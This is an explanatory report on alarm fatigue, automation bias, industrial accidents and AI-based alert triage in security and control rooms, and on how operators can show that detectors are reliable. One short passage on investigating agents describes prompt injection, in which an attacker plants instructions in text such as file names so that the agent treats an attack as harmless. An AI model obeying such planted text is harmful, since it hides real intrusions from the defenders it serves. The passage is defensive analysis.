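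Studies of public warnings also conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that when the share of false warnings in an area was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern US, found that a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people took shelter. People's estimates of that share were unrelated to the actual share. The first study measured casualties and the second relied on what people said they did, which may explain part of the difference.

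### What "99% false positives" means

Security analysts often complain about false alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, five of them in Britain. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. Only two said they used tools based on machine learning, so the results mainly concern tools that use fixed rules.

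The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. Survey answers varied widely. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts, and another found 50 in every 200.

The analysts also used "false positive" to mean two things. Sometimes they meant that no security event had happened. More often, they said, the rule had worked as designed but the activity was legitimate, which one analyst called a benign trigger. For example, a tool correctly flags an outdated version of Java that a customer has decided to keep. Another customer sells drop tables, apparently folding side tables, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

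A more accurate detector would still raise alerts about legitimate activity (benign triggers), because it would lack information about the business. One centre spent time investigating a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, although the networking team sat next to them. Consistent with the interviews, about half of the alerts that Yang and colleagues counted had a legitimate cause.

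Analysts may judge alarms well without being able to say why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a working security operations centre real alarms from that centre. Their decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they could rarely justify them correctly. How good 83% is depends on the mix of alarms, since someone who dismissed every alarm would also score 83% if 83% of them were false. When analysts can't give sound reasons, a supervisor can't easily tell skill from luck, and new staff have little to learn from.

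### How reliable must an aid be?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to find the accuracy at which an aid starts to help. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line through the scores. It crossed zero at 70% accuracy, with a 95% interval of 63% to 77%. Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with 34 comparisons and effect sizes in place of scores:

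d = 7.11 × accuracy − 4.64

This gives d = 0 at an accuracy of 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the interval is much wider, from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, both from the same research group. Without them, there would be no point to estimate where d crosses zero.

Neither figure is a useful standard for a threat detector, because overall accuracy includes every case where the detector correctly raises no alert. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the FAA's software for predicting aircraft conflicts. The software passed 65% when they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but not when they counted none. They also tried precision, which would suit rare events better, but found no reliable link between precision and benefit.

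The experiments also made the aid's mistakes easier to catch, because participants could always see the raw data behind its advice. An operator whose detector combines 143 channels into one score cannot check that score nearly as easily.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task and an aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. When the two conflicted, the students still followed the aid about 65% of the time.

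Doctors did better in a 1999 experiment by Friedman and colleagues, in which they diagnosed written cases before and after consulting diagnostic software. In 6% of cases, they replaced a correct answer with the software's wrong one. The gap between this and the students' 65% is smaller than it looks, because the 6% is a share of all cases, while the 65% counts only cases in which the aid was wrong. But the doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A control room could ask operators to record their own assessment first too, if there is time.

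People also reject good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants worked with an aid that displayed its level of certainty and would be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. They used it so inefficiently that pairs of people combined their judgments better than a person and the aid did.

Better displays might help with both errors. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts a calibrated probability of attack and a recommendation that reflects how harmful each error would be. They assume that a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, so an analyst should escalate an alert when the probability is at least 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. They report large benefits, but the analysts were simulated, each as a fixed threshold applied to a public dataset. The table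 shows the results with a random forest as the detector.

| Simulated display | Escalate when the probability is at least | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Uncalibrated confidence | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Calibrated confidence and error costs | 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

In the simulation, a lower threshold misses fewer attacks, as expected. The simulation can't show whether a person who saw the new display would use that threshold. An extra rule for escalating uncertain alerts, those with probabilities of 45% to 55%, has no effect because they are already above the 9.1% threshold.

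The number of false alarms would also be a problem. The new rule escalated about half of the 37,000 normal records in the dataset's standard test file, if that is the file the researchers used. With their other detector, the new rule's total cost was 43,256, which is higher than the total cost of escalating everything. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 students and practitioners but have not yet run it.

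### When the system is silent

People can stop checking an automated aid that usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers steered a cursor and managed fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. The software sometimes failed to react to a fault. Volunteers noticed about 33% of these failures when the software's reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it alternated between good and bad periods. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

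Students in Skitka's experiment similarly missed events that their aid failed to mention. They noticed these events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

Operators may also be slow to notice that a detector has stopped working. If false alarms arrive independently at an average of r a day, the chance that a working detector raises none for t days is e^(−rt). At three a day, the chance of a silent day is about 5%, so an operator might suspect a fault by the next morning. At one a week, the chance of silence falls to 5% only after three weeks. The fewer false alarms a detector raises, the longer a failure can go unnoticed, which makes the heartbeat signal and test readings more important.

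### The Marshall pipeline spill

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Alarms appeared immediately in Edmonton, Canada, where the pipeline's owner, Enbridge, controlled it, but the staff did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The alarms came from fixed limits and from software that compared the oil entering the pipe with the oil leaving it, neither of which used machine learning.

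The controllers thought the alarms came from column separation, a gap that forms when oil does not completely fill the pipe. Early the next morning they started the line twice and pumped for about an hour and a half in total. More leak alarms followed, and much less oil arrived than they had sent, but they again blamed column separation.

The two restarts released about 683,000 gallons of oil, 81% of the 843,444 gallons spilled. A supervisor had already approved a third restart when someone outside the company, a local utility worker according to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, reported the oil. Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012) reports that three shifts disregarded the alarms. The incoming staff apparently accepted the earlier explanation for them.

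A gap in the oil, called a column separation, was a reasonable first guess during a shutdown, but it became less likely the longer oil went missing, because a gap can hold only a limited amount. Enbridge's procedures required controllers to shut the line down if they could not resolve a column separation within ten minutes. The NTSB blamed inadequate training and also examined the control centre's tolerance for departures from procedure.

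A learned detector could easily produce the same situation. If it raises false alarms at every startup and shutdown, staff will learn to expect them. The Enbridge staff explained away a figure for missing oil, and an alarm that shows only that the data look unusual is easier to explain away.

### The East Palestine derailment

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Eleven of the 38 derailed cars carried hazardous materials. The train had passed three trackside detectors, which used fixed temperature limits. WHYY's *Here’s the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment* gives the detectors' readings in degrees above the air temperature.

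| Detector | Distance from the one before | Reading | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 38°F | None |
| Salem | 11 miles | 103°F | Alert to a help desk |
| East Palestine | 19 miles | 253°F | Alarm to the crew |

The railway's limit for stopping a train was 170°F. WPXI reports that the Salem reading triggered a non-critical alert to the help desk but not to the crew. When the crew finally received an alarm, the engineer began braking at once, but the axle was about to fail. The warning reached the crew too late, so this was not a crew mistake that better supervision of the software could have prevented.

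The federal rail regulator found that a shortage of staff to pass on detector data may have contributed to the derailment, according to Railway Age's *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment*. At roughly 47 mph, the train took about 24 minutes to get from Salem to East Palestine, so the help desk had at most that long to interpret the reading and contact the crew.

A rule based on the temperature trend might have stopped the train earlier. Between the first two detectors, the reading rose by 65°F in 11 miles, or 5.9°F a mile. At that rate, it would have passed 170°F about 11 miles after Salem, about eight miles before the next detector. A learned model could make the same projection.

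Healthy bearings also warm up, so a rule based on this projection, which is easy to make in hindsight, could flag them by mistake. A train of 150 four-axle cars has 1,200 bearings. If the rule wrongly flagged one healthy bearing in 100,000 at each detector, that train would have about a one in five chance of an unnecessary stop after passing 20 detectors.

Better software could not have fully corrected the measurement either. An NTSB investigator said the Salem detector did not show the bearing's true temperature, since a fire burns much hotter than the 103°F above the surrounding air that it recorded (quoted in Salem News, *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary*, 2024). A model trained on such readings would reproduce the error.

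After the accident, the largest railways promised to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart and adopt a common limit of 170°F. Fortune (2024) points out that neither change would probably have altered the outcome. Norfolk Southern already used that limit, and these three detectors were already an average of 15 miles apart, but the bearing failed in the longer of the two gaps between them.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

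Two standards for industrial plants, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682 that grew out of it, give nearly the same figures for how many alarms an operator can handle. Both treat about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, as very likely to be acceptable for one operator position, and about twice that as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time.

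These are rules of thumb based on how long it takes to notice an alarm, find the cause and respond. Staying within them doesn't guarantee that an operator will respond correctly. They cover all the alarms at an operator's position, so a new detector's alarms count toward the same allowance as the existing ones. Three false alarms a day would use 2% of the daily allowance of 150, and 29 would use 19%. Zhan and colleagues' detector, with at least 265 false flags a day before grouping, would exceed the allowance by itself.

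Security centres receive far more alerts than these limits allow. If each position handled 150 alerts a day, the 24,000 to 134,000 daily alerts that Yang and colleagues counted would require between 160 and nearly 900 positions staffed around the clock. Centres instead group alerts or let software sort them, and analysts never look at many of them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes analysts suppressing whole categories of alerts or reading only those that a tool rates as severe, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use.

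Both standards also define an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, which is a useful test for a learned detector. If nobody can say what the operator should do when the anomaly score passes the threshold, the signal should go in a report for engineers and not sound in the control room.

### What useful oversight needs

The experiments and accidents suggest four conditions for catching the system's mistakes, and a rule that puts a person in charge doesn't meet any of them by itself. The operator needs enough time to check a warning and act on it before the harm occurs. Storm forecasts usually leave that time, but earthquake alerts do not. Where a check would take too long, the plant needs a safe default, such as stopping the pumps if a warning is still unexplained after ten minutes and investigating afterwards. The default has to be safe for that process, since an abrupt stop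 can itself cause damage.

The operator also needs a second source of information that doesn't share the system's errors, because rechecking the same anomaly score adds no new evidence. At Marshall, residents had reported a smell to local emergency services nearly 14 hours before the release ended, but those reports did not lead Enbridge to the leak. The controllers could have tested their explanation in minutes by calling someone near the pipeline.

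Operators who notice that something is wrong also need the authority to act. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts at outside security companies could notify a customer but not shut off its connections. Some passed on nearly everything suspicious because they feared blame for missing an attack. During the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, analysts in Bangalore escalated a correct alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Operators should be able to stop a process on reasonable suspicion, or dismiss an alarm, without fearing punishment for an honest mistake.

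Operators also need practice in running the plant without the AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots with the automation switched off. Their hands-on flying was mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Control-room work depends mainly on cognitive skills like these.

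Trainers can also use drills to measure how well oversight works, by inserting wrong recommendations and suppressing alarms in a simulator session without warning the crew. The samples will be small, so the estimates will be imprecise. If a crew catches 15 of 20 planted errors, its catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. The crew may also be more alert in a simulator than on an ordinary night shift, so its true catch rate could be lower.

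## Should software sort alarms or respond without a person?

Software that sorts alarms can help a team that would otherwise leave most of them unread, but few tests have measured how many real attacks it dismisses by mistake. Letting software act on an alarm is riskier. It makes sense where an unnecessary response does little harm and is easy to undo, such as disconnecting an office laptop from the network, but rarely where it could cut off water or power.

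### Volume and speed

Operators automate because there are too many alarms for people to read, and because an attack may do its damage before anyone reads the relevant one. The security operations centre that Yang and colleagues studied received at least 24,000 alerts a day, more than enough to cause alarm fatigue.

The evidence on speed is more mixed. DynoWiper was already running on more than 100 machines at the Polish heating plant when the EDR stopped it, and the plant could have lost many of them if a person had needed to review the alert first. But intruders had been in that network for months, and in the second plant's for eleven days. People had plenty of time to act on the earlier signs if anyone had picked them out, so better sorting would have helped most in that period and automatic response in the last minutes. One set of attacks also can't show whether attacks in general are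 getting faster.

### What a wrongly closed alert costs

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reviews 119 publications, 87 of them in its main analysis, and divides the work into four stages. Filtering closes alerts that look harmless before anyone sees them. Ranking orders the rest by urgency. Correlation links related alerts, such as a suspicious email, an odd login and a large upload, into one incident. In the fourth stage, language models help analysts investigate or do the investigation for them.

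If software ranks a real alert 400th, an analyst may still reach it on a quiet day. If it links the alert to the wrong incident, an analyst who dismisses that incident also dismisses the alert. If a filter or an agent closes the alert, analysts may never see it and so miss an attack that had been detected.

Suppose a centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, its detectors catch 90 of every 100 attacks and raise one alert for each attack they catch, and its analysts recognise every real alert they read.

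| Arrangement | Alerts read a day | Attacks noticed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read everything | 1,000 | 90 |
| Staff read a random tenth | 100 | 9 |
| Filter closes 90% of all alerts and 2% of real ones | 100 | 88 |
| Filter closes 90% of all alerts and 40% of real ones | 100 | 54 |

The survey gives 2% as a typical upper limit for filters in production. A team that reads every alert would miss two more attacks if it used the better filter, or 36 more with the worse one. But a team that can read only a tenth of its alerts would notice far more attacks with either filter. Whether a filter's errors are acceptable depends on what would have happened to those alerts without it.

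Losses also add up across stages. If a filter loses 2% of real alerts, the correlation step 5% and an investigating agent 3%, together they lose about 10%. The centre then notices 81 attacks instead of 90. An attack that sets off several alerts is more likely to be noticed, unless the software makes the same mistake about all of them.

Spot checks are a poor way to measure how many real alerts a filter wrongly closes. Suppose a centre gets 24,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% are real, and its filter closes 90% of all alerts and 2% of the real ones. The filter wrongly closes one real alert about every three weeks, among some 450,000 closures. An analyst who rechecked 100 closed alerts a day at random would find one such mistake about every 12 years. Staff can measure the filter's mistakes faster by planting harmless test attacks and counting how many it closes, but this covers only the kinds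 of attack they think to plant.

Some filters in the survey performed well on real company data. One caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts, but that result comes from a single organisation, and a co-author of the survey helped to develop the filter. Another, DeepCASE, cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. If that figure is a share of all alerts, DeepCASE could still hide up to a tenth of the real alerts in a centre where only 0.01% are real.

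Little of the research comes from working security centres. Nine of 11 representative studies of correlation relied mainly on one family of recordings from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The survey concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

### Ranking alerts by risk

Risk-based alerting is a cheap method that any learned system should have to beat. It ranks alerts with rules that experts write, without machine learning. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five signs of risk:

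- the detection rule that fired has a high severity level;
- many alerts concern the same machine within a short time;
- those alerts are of many different types;
- the type of alert is rare;
- the alerts come at irregular times, unlike those from scheduled jobs.

The study used eight sets of recorded alerts from one company network and four testbeds. Combining the five signs gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single sign and 0.72 for severity alone.

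In the company network, six rules in one monitoring tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week, or about 2,150 a day. If the average scores applied there, about 170 of a day's false alerts would rank above a typical real one, compared with about 600 if alerts were ranked by severity alone. A small team could review 170 alerts a day much more easily than 600.

Ranking does not close any alerts, so the number of missed attacks depends on where analysts stop reading, which AUROC doesn't measure. The researchers did not test the ranking in live operation, and the attack in the company data was simulated. Companies that use the method have reported large improvements, including an 80% drop in alerts, but Uetz and colleagues consider these reports anecdotal. A patient intruder's alerts could also rank low. The people who broke into the Polish heating plant behaved much like its staff, so they might have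 set off few alerts.

### Agents that investigate

A language-model agent reads an alert, searches the logs for related activity, and decides whether to close the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network. They gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack, to five common agent designs built on the same language model.

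The agents often took an empty search result to mean that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Having agents check their own work made their decisions worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. The agents usually reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more. They also did about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, even though a closed alert gets no further review.

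The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work between four agents. The first plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, the second runs the searches, and the third challenges the verdict without sharing the first agent's reasoning. The fourth makes the decision and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It corrected 31 wrong verdicts and turned no correct verdict into a wrong one.

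| Method | Attack alerts missed | Alerts escalated to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Five common designs | 40.4–70.2% | 8.5–14.0% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Escalate two types of web-server alert, close the rest | 2.2% | 17.6% |

The bottom row comes from the paper's breakdown of the alerts. Two types of web-server alert account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a rule that escalated only those two types would have beaten every agent. Nobody could have known to choose that rule in advance, and it would fail on a network where such web-server errors are common. Because those two types dominate the attack alerts, the test mainly measured whether agents can recognise someone scanning a website. The other five attack alerts included two from an intruder gaining administrator rights. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying the other agents' failures on the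 same alerts, so it may do less well on new ones.

Attacks made up 18% of the test alerts, far more than in a working security centre. Judging by its scores, AIDA escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, analysts in a centre with 24,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% are real, would receive about 280 false alerts and two or three real ones each day. Most of the alerts they read would still be false, but they would have about 99% fewer to read.

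*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent system whose data are closer to real conditions than its reporting is. The study used several thousand investigations recorded at working security centres but did not run the system live. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security company. On alerts that needed action, the system had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools.

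The results leave out the share of those alerts that CORTEX missed. With an F1 of 0.78, it could have missed anywhere from none to 36% of them. The paper also reports that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but describes this rate as calculated from the "no action needed" verdicts. Taken literally, 14.2% would be the share of closed alerts that did need action, which are missed alerts rather than false alarms.

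CORTEX took a median of about two and a half minutes per alert, compared with 45 seconds for the single agent. A centre could handle 24,000 alerts a day by running just over 40 copies at once. But two and a half minutes is a long time when a wiper is already running, whereas the canary files at the Polish plant needed no investigation.

Unlike simpler filters, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker can partly control the text they read, such as a file name, and may use it to give them instructions to treat the activity as harmless. The survey's suggested defences include cross-checks between agents and mandatory human review. CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions in OT.

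### Isolating a laptop or a controller

An automatic response changes something on the network or in the plant. The software may isolate a computer (cut its connections), block traffic from an address, or trip a piece of equipment (switch it off to protect it).

Suppose isolating an office laptop costs $200 in lost work and could prevent a $1 million ransomware infection. Under the cost-loss rule, isolation pays when the chance of an attack is above 0.02%. If isolating a pump controller cuts off part of a town's water, at a cost of $1 million, and could prevent $5 million of damage, the threshold is 20%. The earlier detector, with three false alarms a day, had a precision of 9%. An alarm with that precision would justify isolating the laptop but not the controller. Even for laptops, about 1,050 needless isolations a year would cost $210,000.

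Isolating a controller does not always stop the process. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating power after the grid companies lost contact with them. But some controllers depend on readings from elsewhere on the network, such as one that fills a tank until a remote level sensor shows that it is full. Without that reading, the controller may stop the pump or keep pumping until the tank overflows, depending on how engineers programmed it. Staff also can no longer monitor the equipment, possibly in the middle of an attack. Engineers can find out what would happen by disconnecting the controller during planned maintenance.

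An attacker may also set off the response deliberately. If software blocks any address that sends suspicious traffic, an attacker who can forge the control room's address may be able to cut off the control room. If it stops a pump whenever the pressure looks dangerous, an attacker can stop the water by falsifying the readings. When one product can act on thousands of machines, an error in it can disable them all, as happened with CrowdStrike's update.

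### The Sber method and the protective relay

Some faults develop too quickly for anyone to review an alarm. In July 2026 Sber, Russia's largest bank, announced a method that recognises dangerous operating conditions within fractions of a second and commands equipment to correct them, according to CNews' *Искусственный интеллект поможет компаниям избежать простоев и нештатных ситуаций*. The bank intends it for power, industry, telecommunications and transport, and says conventional protection can be too slow, according to ComNews' *В России создан ИИ-метод для предотвращения аварий на производствах* (2026).

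ProKazan's *Новые алгоритмы сделают солнечные станции независимыми от погоды* describes what appears to be the same work, by Sber and two Russian universities. When a cloud covers a solar farm, the voltage can swing, and the farm has no heavy spinning turbine to steady it. The algorithm detects the instability, "freezes" the system in a safe mode, and then uses mathematical models to choose when to return the equipment smoothly to normal operation.

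Reports disagree about whether the method is ready. ProKazan says that it has been shown to work only in computer models and needs further development and trials before it is used at a real site. Ferra.ru's *Сбер разработал ИИ-метод для предотвращения аварий в промышленности* says that it has already been tried and is ready to deploy. ProKazan's account is more specific, and neither CNews nor ComNews mentions a trial at a plant. The research appeared in a journal of the engineering association IEEE, but none of these reports says how often the method acts needlessly or fails to act.

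Needless actions would have to be extremely rare for software to respond without a person. If the method makes ten decisions a second, it makes about 315 million a year. To cause no more than one false trip a year, its false-positive rate could be no higher than about three in a billion.

Power grids already depend on devices that act without a person. A protective relay measures the current in a line and orders a circuit breaker to open if the current is too high. One common type waits for a time t that depends on the measured current I:

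t = k × 0.14 / ((I/Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)

Engineers choose the relay's current threshold Iₛ and its multiplier k. If k is 0.1, the relay trips after about one second at twice the threshold and after 0.3 seconds at ten times the threshold. It never trips at or below the threshold. A technician can test this by feeding the relay known currents and timing it. Testing ten levels of current takes ten tests. A learned model might use 20 readings, and testing every combination of ten levels of each would take 10²⁰ tests.

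Relays also make mistakes. During the 2003 blackout, high current and low voltage on an overloaded Ohio line matched a relay's rule for a distant short circuit. The relay disconnected the line, which had no fault, and failures then spread rapidly. Because the rule was simple, investigators could work out exactly why the relay had acted, and engineers could change the setting.

Bobcek, Bencsik and colleagues argue in *The future of electrical power grid protection* that conventional protection is inadequate on grids where many sources connect through inverters, the electronics that link solar panels and batteries to the grid. Inverters supply little extra current during a fault. If they limit the current to 1.2 times normal and a relay is set to trip at 1.5 times normal, the relay will never trip on a fault that only inverters supply.

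A grid company could add a machine-learning system that can order trips alongside its relays but can't stop a relay from tripping. If the system missed a fault, the company would be no worse off than before, so the main danger would be false trips. The company could measure those by running the system for a year with its commands disconnected.

### Limits on automatic action

Operators can also give software limited authority, for example by allowing it to take only actions that are easy to reverse. BART's trains can return to normal speed within minutes of a false earthquake alert, and a technician can reconnect a laptop almost at once, but restarting a turbine may take hours. Staff have to consider how an action affects the whole process, since closing a valve for a minute is easy to undo but may cause a pump to overheat.

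Another option is to put a time limit on automatic responses. If a block on a connection expires after 15 minutes unless someone renews it, three false alarms a day interrupt the connection for at most 45 minutes. Without a limit, a false alarm on Friday evening might keep the connection down until Monday. An attacker who knows about the limit can wait for the block to expire, so the limit works only if someone investigates within the 15 minutes.

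Engineers and security staff can also agree in advance on what the software may do to each device and under what conditions. For example, it might cut a supplier's remote access when no maintenance is scheduled. The attackers at the Polish wind and solar farms came in through remote logins. The farms could run without outside contact, so cutting off those logins would probably have done little harm. Staff can test a short list of such actions one by one, much as they test a relay. The survey also describes SOCpilot, a system that checks whether actions taken with a language model's help stay within a written policy.

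Under a veto rule, the software announces an action and carries it out after, say, 60 seconds unless someone objects. Under an approval rule, it waits until someone agrees. The choice matters most when nobody responds, because the software then acts only under the veto rule. A veto rule would suit actions on an office laptop, while actions on a controller that keeps the water running would usually need approval.

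Neither rule ensures that the person checks the recommendation. The students in Skitka's experiment accepted wrong advice about 65% of the time. If control-room staff did the same, a veto would stop only about a third of the wrong actions. Sixty seconds may also be too short to check a second source of information.

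## How can an operator show that a system is reliable enough?

An operator can measure a detector's false alarms within months, because a plant runs normally nearly all the time. Showing that the detector rarely misses an attack is much harder, because few operators will ever see enough real attacks to count the misses. Evidence about misses has to come from staged attacks, simulation, old records or other companies, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

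### Why it takes 299 events

Suppose a system misses a share p of real events, and its result on one event doesn't affect its result on the next. The chance that it catches n events in a row is then (1 − p)^n. An operator who wants to claim that p is below 1% has to rule out a system that misses 1% or more and has merely been lucky. If p is exactly 1%, the chance of a clean record is 0.99^n, and if p is larger, the chance is smaller still. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

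0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The operator therefore needs 299 events without a miss. A single miss raises the number to 473.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Events needed if none is missed | Events needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |
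| Misses fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A water company that caught all five attacks it suffered could claim only that its detector misses fewer than 45% of attacks. At one attack a year, it would need to catch every attack for 299 years to claim that the detector misses fewer than 1%, and by then it would have replaced the plant and the detector several times. It would also have to know about any attack it missed. For most of the 300 days that intruders spent in its network, the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, could have reported that it had missed no attacks.

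The same calculation favours the operator when applied to false alarms. If a detector raises none in 90 days, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that it averages fewer than one every 30 days, provided those 90 days include the usual maintenance and weather.

The formula also applies to forecasts. If a utility forecasts a 1% chance of fire on each of 299 independent days and no fire follows, it has fairly good evidence that the true chance was below 1%. This doesn't hold if the utility cuts the power on those days, because the shutoffs may have prevented fires.

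### Where more events can come from

Staged attacks are the most direct substitute for real ones. Engineers send false commands to spare controllers on a test bench, or alter recorded readings as Blakely did at Argonne. They know exactly when each attack began, so they can count the misses. This assumes that real attackers will do similar things. The tests measure the detection rate for each method of attack, but the operator has to guess how often attackers will use each one. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks that force a pump to stop and 20% of attacks that slowly falsify a sensor. If four out of five attacks stop a pump and the rest falsify a sensor, it will catch 80% of them, but if the two methods are equally common, it will catch 57.5%.

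Repeating a test adds less evidence than it seems to. An engineer could run ten kinds of attack 30 times each and report that the detector caught all 300. If the detector always gives the same result for the same kind of attack, the 300 runs count as only ten independent tests, which support only the claim that it misses fewer than 26% of kinds.

Simulation can produce thousands of events cheaply, including ones too dangerous to stage. More runs reduce the statistical error, but they don't correct any difference between the simulator and the plant. That difference was large for Blakely's oscillation attack.

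The main evidence that a forecasting model is reliable is how well it predicts past events. PG&E can run its fire calculation on more than 30 years of weather, but no operator can do the same for cyberattacks. Testing on past events assumes that future fires and storms will resemble old ones, that the model uses only information available at the time, and that its developers didn't use the same events to build it.

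Companies could reach 299 attacks much sooner by pooling their records. If 30 utilities each suffered one attack a year, they would record 300 in ten years. They would all have to use the same version of the product with similar settings, and report the attacks it missed as well as those it caught. The attacks would also have to be independent. The attackers who hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on one day came in through the same make of firewall, so a detector that missed them at one farm would probably have missed them at the others. Those intrusions should therefore count as closer to one test of the detector than to 30.

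### One detector's trial at a water utility

An operator can combine these sources in a staged trial, giving the detector more responsibility only after it passes each test. The company and figures in this example are hypothetical. The company already has alarms with fixed limits for pressure, tank level and chlorine, and wants to add a machine-learning detector that reads 60 sensors and produces a result once a minute.

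The company first sets out what will happen when the detector raises an alarm. The operator will phone a technician, who will have 15 minutes to compare a gauge on the equipment with the reading in the control room. Each check will cost about $200. The detector will not be able to stop a pump.

Next, the company limits false alarms to one a week, which is one in 10,080 verdicts, or about 0.01%. It also requires the detector to catch at least 80% of staged attacks within 30 minutes. If a real attack comes once in ten years, the company will investigate about 520 false alarms for each attack, and only 0.15% of alarms will be correct. At that precision, spending $200 to check each alarm pays for itself if catching an attack saves more than about $130,000, which seems likely for a town's water supply. The company writes all this down before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to choose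 a standard the product has already met.

Engineers first test the detector on recorded data, away from the live system. They train it on one year of data, set its threshold on the next six months, and count false alarms in the six months after that. The detector raises 20 false alarms in those 26 weeks, which is within the budget.

The engineers then stage ten kinds of attack in six versions each. The detector catches 51 of the 60, or 85%, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 93%. The company's existing alarms catch 22. The interval is calculated as if the 60 attacks were independent, but the nine misses were all six replay attacks and three of the six attacks in which a sensor drifted slowly. If real attackers used replay half the time and spread the rest evenly over the other nine kinds, the detection rate would be 47%. The company therefore needs another defence against replay, such as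 a few pressure loggers that report over a separate connection.

For the next six months the detector runs on live data beside the existing alarms, but its alarms go to a log that the control room doesn't see. It raises 61 false alarms in 26 weeks, more than twice the budget. Most of them come on nights when staff clean the filters, because the plant changed its cleaning schedule after the recordings ended. Engineers add the schedule as an input, raise the threshold and restart the count. The detector then raises 12 false alarms in 20 weeks, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.97 a week, just inside the budget.

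The earlier attack results no longer apply because the engineers have changed the detector. They write 60 new versions of the ten attacks, and the detector catches 48. This is exactly the required 80%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 68%. The detector would have had to catch at least 55 for the whole interval to lie above 80%. The requirement should have specified whether the test result or the lower end of the interval had to reach 80%. The company now has to decide.

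The company accepts the result and puts the detector into service. It keeps the old alarms running and sets two conditions for switching the detector off. One is eight or more false alarms in four weeks. At the measured rate of 0.6 a week, this would happen by chance in about 0.3% of four-week periods. If drift raised the rate to three a week, it would happen in 91% of them.

Drift can also make a detector miss more attacks without raising more false alarms. So each month engineers feed it ten altered recordings, and they switch it off if it catches five or fewer. With a true detection rate of 80%, they would switch it off needlessly about once every two and a half years. If the rate had fallen to 40%, they would have an 83% chance of switching it off in the first month.

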